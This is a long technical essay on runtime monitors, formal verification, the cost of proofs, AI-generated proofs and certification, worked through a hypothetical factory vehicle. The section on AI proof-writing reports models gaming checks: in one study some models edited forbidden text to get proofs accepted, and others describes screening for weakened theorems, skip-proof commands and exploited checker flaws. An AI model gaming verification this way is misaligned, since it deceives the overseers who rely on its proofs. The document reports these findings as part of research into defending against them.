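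In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues suggest recalibrating monitors at set intervals as part of maintenance, and keeping logs so that engineers can study failures the monitors missed. Recalibration is probably the most practical answer to slow drift, but it needs newly labelled data and doesn't protect against changes that occur between recalibrations. It also can't make the detector more accurate. If the detector has become worse in the dark, well-calibrated confidence values will only make the vehicle slow down more often. And if engineers reset the braking monitor's normal range using data from worn brakes, it will accept late stops as normal.

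### Evidence from operation that would settle the question

These studies use archived data, distorted images and simulations. A convincing field study would follow monitors in several working plants for at least a year, to include a winter, a change of product and some replaced sensors. The engineers would fix all thresholds beforehand and record every later recalibration.

The hardest part is finding the hazards that the monitor misses. In the example with a million decisions, five missed hazards are spread among roughly 990,000 decisions without an alarm, so a random check would have to cover about 200,000 of them to find one. Plants would need an independent record, for example from ceiling sensors, and staged tests with dummies. To support a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence, a monitor has to detect 59 independent hazards without a miss. It would have to do this separately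 for the weeks after a change, because a good yearly average could hide a failure during that period.

For each hazard, the study should record whether the alarm came early enough to stop the vehicle and whether anyone responded. Some vehicles could run the monitor in shadow mode, with their existing protection still active. If the vehicles with active monitors had fewer near misses with an acceptable loss of driving time, including after conditions changed, the case for starting with monitors would be strong. If the monitors detected slow drift but missed sudden hazards, manufacturers should use them to schedule maintenance and rely on a separate fallback to protect people.

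## Does a proof about one part protect the whole system?

A proof doesn't drift out of calibration in winter, but it covers only what its specification and assumptions describe. If the specialist proves the factory vehicle's braking controller correct, the vehicle can still hit a worker for any of three reasons:

- The specification omits something that matters.
- One of the proof's assumptions is false in operation.
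- The controller works as specified, but the vehicle as a whole is unsafe.

The first two are easy to confuse. Tan cites a 1997 argument by Zave and Jackson that a specification satisfies a requirement only together with knowledge of the surroundings:

specification + domain knowledge → requirement

Suppose the vehicle must stop within 1 metre of where it receives a stop command. The specification requires the controller to apply full braking force at once, and the domain knowledge is that full force slows the vehicle by 2 metres per second every second. A verifier can check the code against the specification, but it can't check whether the floor has enough grip for the vehicle to slow at that rate. It also can't check whether the requirement is complete. A controller that stopped the vehicle in time and drove off again a second later would meet the requirement, even with a person still in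 front.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In each, several servers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol, a set of rules that keeps the copies consistent. The researchers read the code, tested it and disturbed its network and disk operations. They found 16 bugs:

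| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | After a temporary error, a restarted server ignored its saved data and answered as if nobody had ever stored any |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, the build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Specifications | 2 | A server could execute the same request twice and still meet its specification |
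| Protocols | 0 | None |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from false assumptions about the environment it runs in. Verdi's developers, for example, assumed that one read from the network always delivers a complete request. When only part of a request arrived, the server crashed. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang.

One crash occurred inside a verified function that listed the entries another server had missed. The function ran out of memory when that server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use.

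To demonstrate the gap in IronFleet's specification, the researchers disabled the protection against duplicate requests by changing seven lines of code. The program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers didn't consider this a bug, because their interpretation of the proved property differed from the researchers'. Under either interpretation, a customer would have been wrong to assume that a verified server would never execute an order twice.

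The researchers spent more than eight months on the search and looked specifically for protocol bugs, so the zero in the table is impressive. They also examined a year of bug reports for four unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more users. But they give a plausible reason for the difference, which is that a bug in verified code survives only if an error in the specification or the tools happens to hide it.

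Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that formally verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other methods using the same resources. The study can't show how the two would compare, but it does support the narrower claim that proof removed the kind of error it targeted and left the others in place.

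### What a neural-network verifier proves

Engineers can check learned components with a neural-network verifier, which takes a trained network, a bounded set of inputs and a condition on the output. The verifier proves that the condition holds for every input in the set, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time.

For example, a tiny network has an input *x* between −1 and 1 and two neurons, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, −*x*). Its output is *y* = *a* + *b*, and an engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5.

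1. The verifier first bounds each neuron separately. Both lie between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2, which isn't good enough.
2. It then splits the inputs at zero. If *x* is positive, *b* is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is negative, *a* is 0 and *y* is again at most 1.
3. The condition holds in both halves, so the proof is complete. It covers infinitely many inputs, which no number of tests could.

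A network with 300 such neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive ones. Good verifiers calculate tighter bounds than those in this example, so they need far fewer splits.

### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known test case for these tools comes from ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to issue its turn advisories. Each network has 300 neurons, receives five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and chooses one of five advisories. Ten properties describe how the networks should behave. One is that they must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

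Some of the original proofs took days, and others never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have now settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved that the property holds in 139 and found counterexamples in the other 47.

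A network that satisfied every property might still not prevent a collision, because each property concerns a single advisory and avoiding a collision depends on a series of them. For example, a network could obey the rule about approaching aircraft by advising alternating left and right turns, which would leave the aircraft it advises flying almost straight ahead.

To detect this, engineers need a closed-loop analysis, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's course and the new positions become the next input. Bak and Tran (2022) carried one out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Even under generous assumptions, including perfect sensors, aircraft that follow every advisory instantly and an intruder that flies straight, they found situations in which the networks steered the aircraft into a collision. A manufacturer that had relied on the 139 proofs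 would have missed these collisions. The result applies to an early prototype and doesn't show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe.

### Sizes and properties within reach in 2026

In the competition's main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 cases, or 94%. The results for individual benchmarks give a better idea of what verifiers can do:

| Task of the network | Parameters | Property | Cases settled by the best tool |
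|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules for single advisories | 186 of 186 |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays within limits or moves in the right direction when sensor readings change | 62 of 62 |
| Recognising indoor objects | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Same answer after a tiny camera movement, for example 0.01 millimetres | 99 of 100 |
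| Sorting photographs into 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same answer after slight changes to the pixels | 160 of 200 |

The second row is the most encouraging for industry. Collins Aerospace supplied the networks, and seven tools settled every case. The inputs are sensor readings with a physical meaning, so engineers can state useful properties. The third row shows how narrow a proof about images can be, because the factory vehicle's camera shakes by much more than a hundredth of a millimetre.

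The percentages depend on how the people who proposed each benchmark chose its cases. The α,β-CROWN team selected the photographs itself and left out those for which a simple method could prove the property. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of the small language model that Alves and Vermeersch tested. Some of the properties to be proved for it allow only one pixel to change.

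Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this doesn't guarantee a useful network. Ladner and colleagues include classifiers of this kind that sort small photographs into ten classes. One classified 83.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. For 66.0% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the answer would stay correct if each pixel value changed by up to 2 brightness steps out of 255. For another network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A person detector that was right on only 57% of images would be useless even if its robustness were proved.

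Verifiers' results can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these answers came from an unfinished tool, but even α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark with hidden counterexamples designed to catch faulty verifiers. The runner-up, vibecheck, gave none in the main track, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Many verification methods also treat a network's calculations as exact, while the computer that runs it rounds the results, so a borderline case can come out differently in operation. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

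### Why "detects every person" has no ready specification

A verifier needs a bounded set of inputs, but nobody can define the set of all images that contain a person within 4.4 metres. Delseny and colleagues call this difficulty specifiability and list it among the seven main challenges for certifying machine learning. Researchers use two substitutes for this set, but both leave out some people the system needs to detect.

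The first is to start from an example image and allow small changes to it. If *x*ᵢ is the value of pixel *i* in the original, the verifier considers every image *x*′ for which

|*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every *i*

The competition includes a simplified object detector that proposes five boxes for each of 169 regions of a small image. The property holds if, after any allowed change, at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence.

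For the vehicle, such a proof would cover every slight alteration of one photograph of a worker. But if the worker steps to the side, the pixels along his outline change from the colour of his overalls to that of the rack behind him. This change is usually far more than 2 steps out of 255, so the proof doesn't cover the new image. A thousand proofs for a thousand photographs could usefully show that camera noise won't make the detector lose the workers in them, but they wouldn't cover workers in other positions.

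The second substitute is a network that generates images. In one benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a road scene with a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier checks whether the estimate stays close to the true distance for every input within small ranges. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 cases and disproved 12.

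This is closer to what the manufacturer wants, because the inputs describe a scene instead of individual pixels. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If it can't produce an image of a worker crouching under a tarpaulin, the specification omits that case, and people might not notice the gap. The generator therefore becomes part of the trusted computing base.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that the learned component produce an explicit description of the scene, with an estimate of its uncertainty, because safety requirements concern objects, their positions and how they move. Engineers can then state and prove properties of the software that uses this description. For example, they could prove that the vehicle always stops when the description includes a person. They would still need tests and uncertainty estimates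 to assess whether the description includes a person who is in the aisle.

### Testing and monitoring the assumptions

Supporters of proof reply that every method depends on assumptions, and that engineers can test the ones a proof makes explicit. Fonseca and colleagues tested Verdi's connecting code without the verified part. They checked the properties that the proof assumed, such as that messages arrive unaltered. Their tools also duplicated and reordered messages and interrupted disk operations. The connecting code typically has only a few hundred lines, so testing it takes far less work than testing the whole system.

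The researchers' complete toolkit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They built it after studying these bugs, so that figure is a poor guide to how many new ones it would find. The toolkit also missed the function that ran out of memory. That function depended on an assumption nobody had written down.

The manufacturer can also monitor some of the assumptions in operation. The specialist would go through the braking proof and look for a check for each one:

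| Assumption of the proof | Check in operation | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes slow the vehicle by at least 2 metres per second every second | Speed readings during each stop | The first stop on a wet floor |
| The floor is level | Tilt sensor | A ramp that begins within the stopping distance |
| The speed reading is correct | Comparison with a second, independent sensor | A fault that affects both sensors |
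| The controller reacts in time | A separate timer that applies the brakes if the controller's regular signal is late | A controller that sends the signal but ignores stop commands |
| The compiler translated the code correctly | No direct check | Any error in the translation |

The same table can serve as a contract between components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* suggests such contracts should also cover sensor quality, response times and the conditions under which a learned component is suitable. If a condition no longer holds, the component should report that its output is unknown or degraded so the rest of the system can respond. The proposal is part of a research agenda, and how well it works in a plant is still an open question.

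Monitoring helps most with false assumptions, although some alarms come only after the first dangerous stop. It can also catch some unsafe combinations of correct parts. For example, if the contract limits the vehicle to 2 metres per second, a monitor can reject a setting of 3 from the fleet server before the vehicle moves. But a monitor derived from the proof can't reveal a requirement the engineers forgot. If they never required the vehicle to stay at rest, the monitor won't raise an alarm when it drives off.

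### Attacking the specification

Red teams can look for forgotten requirements because the specification doesn't limit what they try. The team that attacked Boeing's helicopter could examine both the components and the connections between them, and it found no exploitable vulnerability in the re-engineered parts. A red team can therefore find problems in all three gaps, but it can't show that none remain, because its result covers only the attacks it had the time and skill to try on one version of the system.

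Engineers can automate part of this work by testing the specification itself. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that disables random pieces of a verified program and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may be missing a requirement. In three IronFleet functions, the tool needed an average of 377, 18 and 8,015 attempts to disable the protection against duplicate requests without failing verification. The researchers knew where to look, so a search without that knowledge would take longer.

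The specialist could delete the line of code that keeps the vehicle's brakes applied after a stop, then rerun the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification needs another rule. This check takes little effort for a small controller, but it only reveals requirements that the code already meets. It would miss a danger that neither the programmer nor the specialist thought of, because the code would have no line written to prevent it.

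### Extending the proof

Another reply is to prove more about the system. The seL4 project extended its proof from the C code down to the machine code for one type of processor, so the result no longer depends on the compiler. Klein and colleagues also report a sound upper limit on how long the kernel's operations can take. A controller that must react within a fixed time needs such a limit, which a proof of correct results doesn't provide. Engineers at Rockwell Collins worked at the hardware level and proved that a processor's internal steps carry out its instructions correctly.

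Each of these extensions removes an assumption from the list, and the bug study suggests that this helps. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the connecting code of IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components of the three systems. Still, a proof of a processor's design doesn't cover a damaged chip. Verified tools can also contain errors. An earlier study that Fonseca and colleagues cite found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof.

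Engineers can also extend a proof to cover the machine's motion, which addresses the problem with the ACAS Xu networks. In one benchmark of the 2026 competition, each case combines a controller, a model of the machine and its safety limits in a single network. The verifier must show that a machine starting anywhere in a safe region stays within its limits and never leaves that region. This requirement resembles the condition for recoverable states in a switch-and-fallback design. Three tools settled all 12 cases, proving six and disproving six.

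These machines are simple. Two to six numbers describe each machine's state, and the combined network has at most about 4,000 parameters. The proofs also rely on the model of the machine. In a similar benchmark for a small drone, a neural network approximates how the drone moves, so the proof applies to the real drone only if the approximation is good enough.

Such a model could include the vehicle's speed, its distance from a pallet and the state of its brakes. The specialist could use it to prove that correct commands always lead to a safe stop, even after a change of speed or a delayed message. To add the detector, the specialist would need a limit on how late the detector can report a person or how many images in a row it can miss. No verifier can supply that limit for every person who might walk into the aisle, so the manufacturer would have to estimate it from tests. The proof of the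 whole vehicle would be only as reliable as that estimate.

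## What does each route cost, and is AI making proof cheaper?

A proof about the factory vehicle's braking controller would support a stronger claim than a monitor would, but the manufacturer can pay for only one specialist for one year. The table compares what each of the four positions costs and delivers. M marks an entry based on a measurement or count from at least one published project, and J marks a judgement, including conclusions drawn from how a method works.

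| | Estimates and monitors | Proof of the most critical part | Switch and fallback | Light methods, with proof at a few boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to code | Little or none (J) | Often a rewrite of the part (J) | New switch and fallback, perhaps a new sensor (J) | Models and tests about 20% of the product's size at ShardStore (M) |
| Added delay in operation | From one comparison per answer to five networks instead of one (J) | None from the proof itself (J) | One check per cycle, which took under 100 milliseconds on the rover (M) | None (J) |
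| Specialist staff | Someone who understands the data (J) | 20 to 27 person-years for seL4 (M) | One specialist for a simple stop, more for other fallbacks (J) | 21 person-months at ShardStore (M) |
| Effect on releases | Releases continue during a trial in shadow mode (J) | The first release waits for the proof (J) | The first release waits for a new safety case (J) | 21 minutes of checks per code change at Firecracker (M) |
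| Work after each update | New labelled data and a new trial (J) | Repair of every proof that the change breaks (J) | None if only the main controller changes (J) | New or revised models, which a third of ShardStore's engineers had written (M) |
| Strength of the claim | Statistical, and weaker when conditions change (M) | Every behaviour within the assumptions, with no protocol bugs found in three verified systems (M) | Any main controller, if the sensors and the fallback work (J) | Finds bugs but can't show that none are left (M) |

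Each M comes from one or a few projects, most of which had experts available. The first column has only one M, which concerns the strength of the claim, so the view that monitors are cheap rests mainly on how easy they are to install.

### The effort behind seL4 and CompCert

Published figures for the effort of verifying seL4 differ. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the project at about 20 person-years, with over 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines. Neither source breaks down its total. He and colleagues use theirs to illustrate the effort of writing specifications and proofs, and ARIA's larger figure may include other work, such as the later security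 proofs. For the verified compiler CompCert, ARIA gives six person-years and roughly 100,000 lines of proof.

The seL4 totals come to 340 to 500 lines of verified code per person-year. At that rate, the manufacturer's specialist could verify the braking logic and the speed cap but little else. The rate is probably too low for a small controller, because later projects can reuse methods and tools. Effort also fell sharply at Rockwell Collins when the company moved on to a simpler processor.

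These totals exclude the work of updating proofs when the code changes. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) notes that each development of the seL4 kernel brings new properties to prove and old proofs to maintain, which adds to the human effort. Measured figures for this work are hard to find. As a rough guide, if the vehicle's verified code has 400 lines, 40 of them change each year, and a changed line takes as long to verify as a new one, the repairs would take about 130 to 190 hours a year at the seL4 rate. They could take longer, because one changed line can break proofs about unchanged code. They also continue after the specialist's year is over, so the manufacturer has to train one of its own engineers or keep paying for outside help.

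### What monitors cost to run

A monitor needs computing power, labelled data, recalibration and people to handle its alarms. The computing power needed is usually small for a rule about braking, but large for an ensemble or repeated queries to a language model.

The other costs are mostly working hours. The table lists estimates for the invented vehicle, with the proof repairs for comparison, assuming that all vehicles run the same software in similar conditions.

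| Yearly work | Assumptions | One vehicle | Twenty vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrating the detector's estimates | 1,000 images four times a year, 10 seconds each | 11 hours | 11 hours |
| Testing a retrained detector | 3,000 encounters twice a year, 30 seconds each | 50 hours | 50 hours |
| Handling false alarms about late stops | One every other day per vehicle over 300 days, half an hour each | 75 hours | 1,500 hours |
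| Repairing proofs | 40 changed lines at the seL4 rate | 130–190 hours | 130–190 hours |

The monitors and the proofs take similar amounts of work for a single vehicle. With twenty vehicles, handling the alarms alone takes most of a full-time job, because every vehicle raises its own. If the engineers reduced the alarms to one per vehicle per month, the 1,500 hours would fall to 120. A manufacturer with a large fleet should therefore spend more on reducing false alarms before it installs a monitor on every vehicle.

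The labelling times are too low because they cover only the minutes someone spends looking at images and leave out the time needed to collect them. One vehicle that meets 200 people a day needs 15 days to collect 3,000 encounters.

A manufacturer that pays for a proof still needs a runtime monitor, because a proof can't detect worn brake pads.

### Seven users of Dezyne

Engineers often expect formal methods to disrupt the way they work. For *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025) questioned seven engineers who use the commercial tool Dezyne, from companies including ASML, Philips and Thermo Fisher. In Dezyne, engineers write each component as a state machine with a precisely defined interface. A model checker looks for faults such as deadlocks, in which components wait for each other forever, and the tool then generates C or C++ code from the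 checked design.

The engineers reported only minor changes to their development and operation work. They spent less effort finding defects, and the code that controls hardware improved. Most of the change was in design, where they had to think harder about what they were modelling. Chiari and colleagues conclude that formal methods don't disrupt existing processes, but this understates the disruption for a company with an old product. The vehicle's manufacturer finished the design stage three years ago, and using Dezyne would mean designing the braking logic again in a new language.

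Four of the seven considered the tool highly scalable. One component was too large to check, so engineers split it into smaller ones, which took minutes each. All seven found it hard to express complicated algorithms, which fits Thales's difficulty with numerical calculations. All seven also thought that formal methods shorten the time to market, but five thought it possible to assess a complex system without them.

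The sample is small and probably favours Dezyne. The vendor's management chose the candidates, and one of the paper's authors works for the vendor. All the engineers had used Dezyne for at least six months, so the study doesn't include anyone who gave up in the first weeks. It also collected opinions on cost instead of measuring it, and the paper calls on companies to publish the economic benefits. The results are useful evidence about model checking with generated code, but they provide little evidence about the kind of interactive proof that took at least 20 person-years for seL4.

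### What the vericoding benchmark measured

AI models could change these costs by writing the proofs. The largest early test was *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025). In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program satisfies it. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a tool for verifying Rust code).

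One task is to add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits. The specification has two conditions:

- value(add(*a*, *b*)) = value(*a*) + value(*b*)
- every digit of the result is 0 or 1

The model submits code and a proof, and the verifier accepts them or returns error messages. On most tasks, the model had five attempts. Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on roughly 6,900 of the specifications:

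| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Verus | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

People usually quote the first column, but a company that uses one model should expect results closer to the second. Dafny does best partly because an automatic solver fills in many proof steps. Verus also uses a solver, but the model has to handle details such as numbers that grow too large for the memory that holds them. In Lean, the model has to produce the proof steps itself, and it received the state of its proof only five times per task, while a human user sees it constantly.

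Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. Arithmetic on long numbers, as in the example, was among the hardest. At least one model solved 48% of these tasks in Dafny, but only 5% in Verus.

The paper also reports rapid progress on an older benchmark in which models add the missing proof hints to finished Dafny programs. In June 2024, one model had a success rate of 68%. About a year later, the best single model reached 89%, and the rate was 96% when counting any success among several models.

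### Results from 2026

Newer studies go beyond small exercises. One, by He and colleagues, tested AI on theorems from seL4 itself. The team trained small models, with up to seven billion parameters, to suggest the next step of a proof. The theorem prover Isabelle runs each suggestion, and other tools repair failed steps and discard steps that lead to a statement with a counterexample. The search continues from the most promising proof state. If the search gets stuck, an automatic tool called Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof.

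The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in the benchmark. An earlier system had proved 88 of 1,077 (8.2%). Experts working with the new system needed 71.1% less effort to write proofs. That reduction applies only to writing proofs, so the saving on a whole project is smaller. If the vehicle's specialist would have spent six months of the year writing proofs and six on specifications and code changes, the system would save a little over four of the twelve months.

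General coding agents may need no special training to write proofs. Kan and Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave whole lemmas, the intermediate statements of a proof, to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7. Without help from an expert in the theorem prover Coq, the agent proved every lemma they selected, including all 318 in a library where earlier AI systems had proved barely one in eight. If the library's published proofs were in the model's training data, the result overstates how well the agent would do on a company's private code. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) mentions another project in which AI helped produce 10,000 lines of code and proof.

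In those two tests, people had already stated what to prove and written the program. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) had agents write both the code and the proofs for 43 projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. The best agent completed 27 of the projects, and there were ten that no agent completed. The agents had most trouble with properties that involve several modules. They tried to prove each specification separately, whereas an experienced proof engineer would first build up a set of shared lemmas.

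Agents sometimes succeeded by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specification. That could be an advantage for new software. But in an existing product, the original algorithm may be complicated because it has to be fast, and if the specification doesn't set a speed requirement, an agent can replace it with a slow one.

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the work of maintaining a product, using 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. In one, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the edges of the plot from too few points. The formal specification requires the edges to enclose every point, and each edge to touch at least one point so that a plot a thousand times too large would not pass.

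Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85.0% of the problems according to the projects' hidden tests. Ma and colleagues then had AI auditors look for inputs on which the fixes behaved differently from the ones that the developers had accepted. Only 58.2% of the problems still counted as solved, so almost a third of the fixes that passed the tests were faulty. The researchers also varied how much help the agent received:

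| Help for the agent | Problems fixed, according to the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| None | 85.0% |
| A verifier, for specifications that the agent writes itself | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The places in the code that need to change | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

The ranges cover three verifiers. Giving an agent a correct specification helped much more than telling it where to make the change. An agent that had to write its own specification gained almost nothing.

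The proofs cover a version of each fix written in a language the verifier can handle, not the Python code itself, and they rely on stated assumptions about every existing function the fix calls. Tests and AI auditors check that this version matches the Python code. For a C++ product like the one at BAE Systems, someone would have to build and maintain a similar way of connecting the proofs to the code.

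The results suggest that AI is making proof much cheaper where a good specification already exists. This applies to the braking controller once the specialist has written down the stop and resume rules, but not to the person detector, which has no specification for a model to start from.

### Why a small checker doesn't need to trust the AI

A formal proof is a series of steps, each of which must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding a proof may take thousands of failed attempts, but a program can check it just by comparing each step with the rules. In Isabelle, Coq and Lean, a small core program called the kernel does this. If an AI model cites a lemma that doesn't exist or makes a mistake in its logic, the kernel rejects the proof, and only computing time is lost. Proof is unusually well suited to AI because the kernel catches these mistakes, while errors in ordinary generated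 code can go unnoticed for years.

The argument holds only if the model can't get a result accepted by weakening the theorem, adding a convenient assumption or inserting a command that makes the tool skip the proof. Bursuc and colleagues had to screen the submissions for such tricks. Ye and colleagues copied only the permitted parts of each submission into a fresh version of the project, and rejected proofs that relied on unapproved assumptions.

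In *CAPRI*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) had AI models try to repair 12 broken Isabelle proofs in 180 runs under various conditions. Isabelle accepted 144 of the results, but in six of those the model had altered text that it wasn't allowed to change. All six came from set-ups in which the model could edit the whole file. When it could edit only the proof, it made no forbidden changes and produced 29 valid repairs in 36 runs, compared with 31 for the equivalent set-up with full access. The vehicle's manufacturer could use the same restriction and lose few valid repairs.

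The checker also has to be correct. Dafny and Verus rely on a solver that is far larger than a kernel, so they have a larger trusted computing base. ARIA expects AI systems that search for proofs to find any flaw in a checker, because exploiting a flaw is another way to get a proof accepted. For this reason, ARIA lists proof checkers among the software it wants teams to verify.

None of these precautions helps if the specification is wrong. In the example with binary numbers, if the second condition were missing, a program could add 2 and 3 by returning a list with the single "digit" 5, and the proof would still succeed. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions, about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations of the original specifications.

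Models that write their own specifications have a different weakness. In the study by Ma and colleagues, only 56% of such specifications passed an audit. They were usually right about the functions they covered but left out others that the task required. Suppose the manufacturer asks an agent to limit the vehicle to 1.6 metres per second after a late stop. The agent specifies the speed-cap function correctly and proves it, but leaves out the controller's restart routine, which resets the limit to 2 metres per second. In the study, about half of the specifications failed the audit even when the agent had fixed the problem successfully, so a completed proof was a poor sign that the specification was complete.

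AI can help find some of these errors. In *Vero*, an agent can prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, and such proofs exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed. This method doesn't catch specifications that are too weak, because those are easy to satisfy. An engineer who knows the machine still has to read the specification and look for what is missing.

### DARPA's PROVERS programme

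Two government programmes are trying to turn such results into tools for industry. DARPA's *PROVERS*, a 42-month programme in three phases, aims to let ordinary software developers use formal methods with little effect on their existing work. Its tools are supposed to guide engineers towards designs that are easy to prove and to reduce the work of repairing proofs after a change. A red team attacks the results, and a separate research centre measures them. If DARPA publishes the centre's measurements, they could provide the maintenance figures missing from the cost comparison.

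The INSPECTA project, which is moving Collins's drone software onto seL4, belongs to this programme and has some early figures for AI assistance. Tahat and colleagues first gave the requirements for an infant incubator to an OpenAI coding model without further guidance. After more than 33 minutes and about 19 million input tokens (fragments of text), it hadn't finished a single block of contracts. The team then gave the model reusable rules for turning a sentence in the requirements into a contract. With these rules, it completed all the contracts, more than 40 in total. In a second experiment, it took less than 20 minutes to repair the application code so that all the checks passed.

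The improvement is large, but the team also used the incubator to develop the rules. The demonstrations recorded after the rules were introduced used a newer version of the model than the earlier ones, which may account for part of the difference. The next test, on another company's software, will show more about whether the rules work elsewhere.

### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme had planned to pay a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop specialised AI for this kind of work, but stopped the selection in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. The programme would instead extend its mathematical tools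 to more kinds of software and hardware. As a first demonstration, he suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly rely on internet connections.

The £20 million call of May 2026 followed from this change. ARIA wants three to six "blue teams" to build security software with machine-checked proofs and use AI as a central part of the work. Each team gets about £2.5 million to £3.5 million. An independent red team gets £2 million to £3 million to attack what they build. The work runs in eight-week cycles:

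1. For six weeks, each blue team builds and verifies a component against a declared specification and a description of the attacker. The red team can watch.
2. For one week, the red team tries to break the component and documents its attacks.
3. For one week, the blue team studies the report and chooses its next target with ARIA.

The short cycles let ARIA raise its ambitions as AI improves. The red team looks for what the proofs leave out, including methods of attack that a blue team's description omits. The teams must also publish their specifications and proofs so others can look for gaps too.

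ARIA is particularly interested in components that operators can add to old infrastructure without redesigning it, such as a verified gateway in front of an existing control system. This resembles the fourth position, in which engineers prove the code at a boundary and leave most of the old code unchanged.

ARIA expects a team of two to four people to spend up to £200,000 on computing per eight-week cycle. For a team of three, that is up to about £67,000 each, far more than most engineers earn in that time. The budget is for ambitious research, and a braking controller would need much less. But it suggests that AI can shift some of the cost from specialists to computing.

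There are no results yet. The programme was due to start on 1 September 2026, so even a team that began on time won't finish its first cycle until late October. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page says ARIA will announce the successful teams in the coming months. Blue teams can still apply, and the next deadline is 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

### Signs that proof has become routine

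Proof is already routine in a few places, such as Firecracker and some of Airbus's flight software. For most manufacturers, a year of normal releases in which the product's own engineers kept all the proofs valid without a specialist's help would be better evidence than another benchmark score that proof is practical. The company would have to record the hours and computing costs, including those for failed attempts, and compare them with the cost of the tests the proofs replaced.

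The specifications need a separate test, because AI could make proofs cheaper even when the specification is wrong. Independent reviewers or a red team should look for missing requirements, and the number they find should fall over successive releases. At least some of the evidence should come from old, poorly documented code, because new projects can choose designs that are easy to prove.

The vehicle's manufacturer can run its own trial without waiting for such a study. Once the specialist has proved the braking logic, the company can take the last 20 changes to the controller from its version history and make similar changes to the verified code, one at a time. After each change, one of its own engineers tries to repair any broken proofs, using an AI assistant that may edit only the proofs. If most repairs take less than a day, the company can probably maintain the proof after the specialist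 leaves. If the engineer gets stuck on every third change, the company should limit the proof to the few rules that rarely change and rely on tests for the rest.

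## What do certifiers and regulators accept?

If the vehicle's manufacturer proves its braking logic correct, an external assessor still has to decide how much to rely on the proof. Some standards let a proof replace tests, while others treat it as additional evidence. The rules for monitors and uncertainty estimates are less settled because these tools mostly guard learned components, whereas the established standards assume that engineers write the software from requirements.

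### Integrity levels and formal verification

Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, has five levels. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, and level E is for software whose failure doesn't affect safety. A team has to meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E. At level C, tests must execute every statement in the code. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

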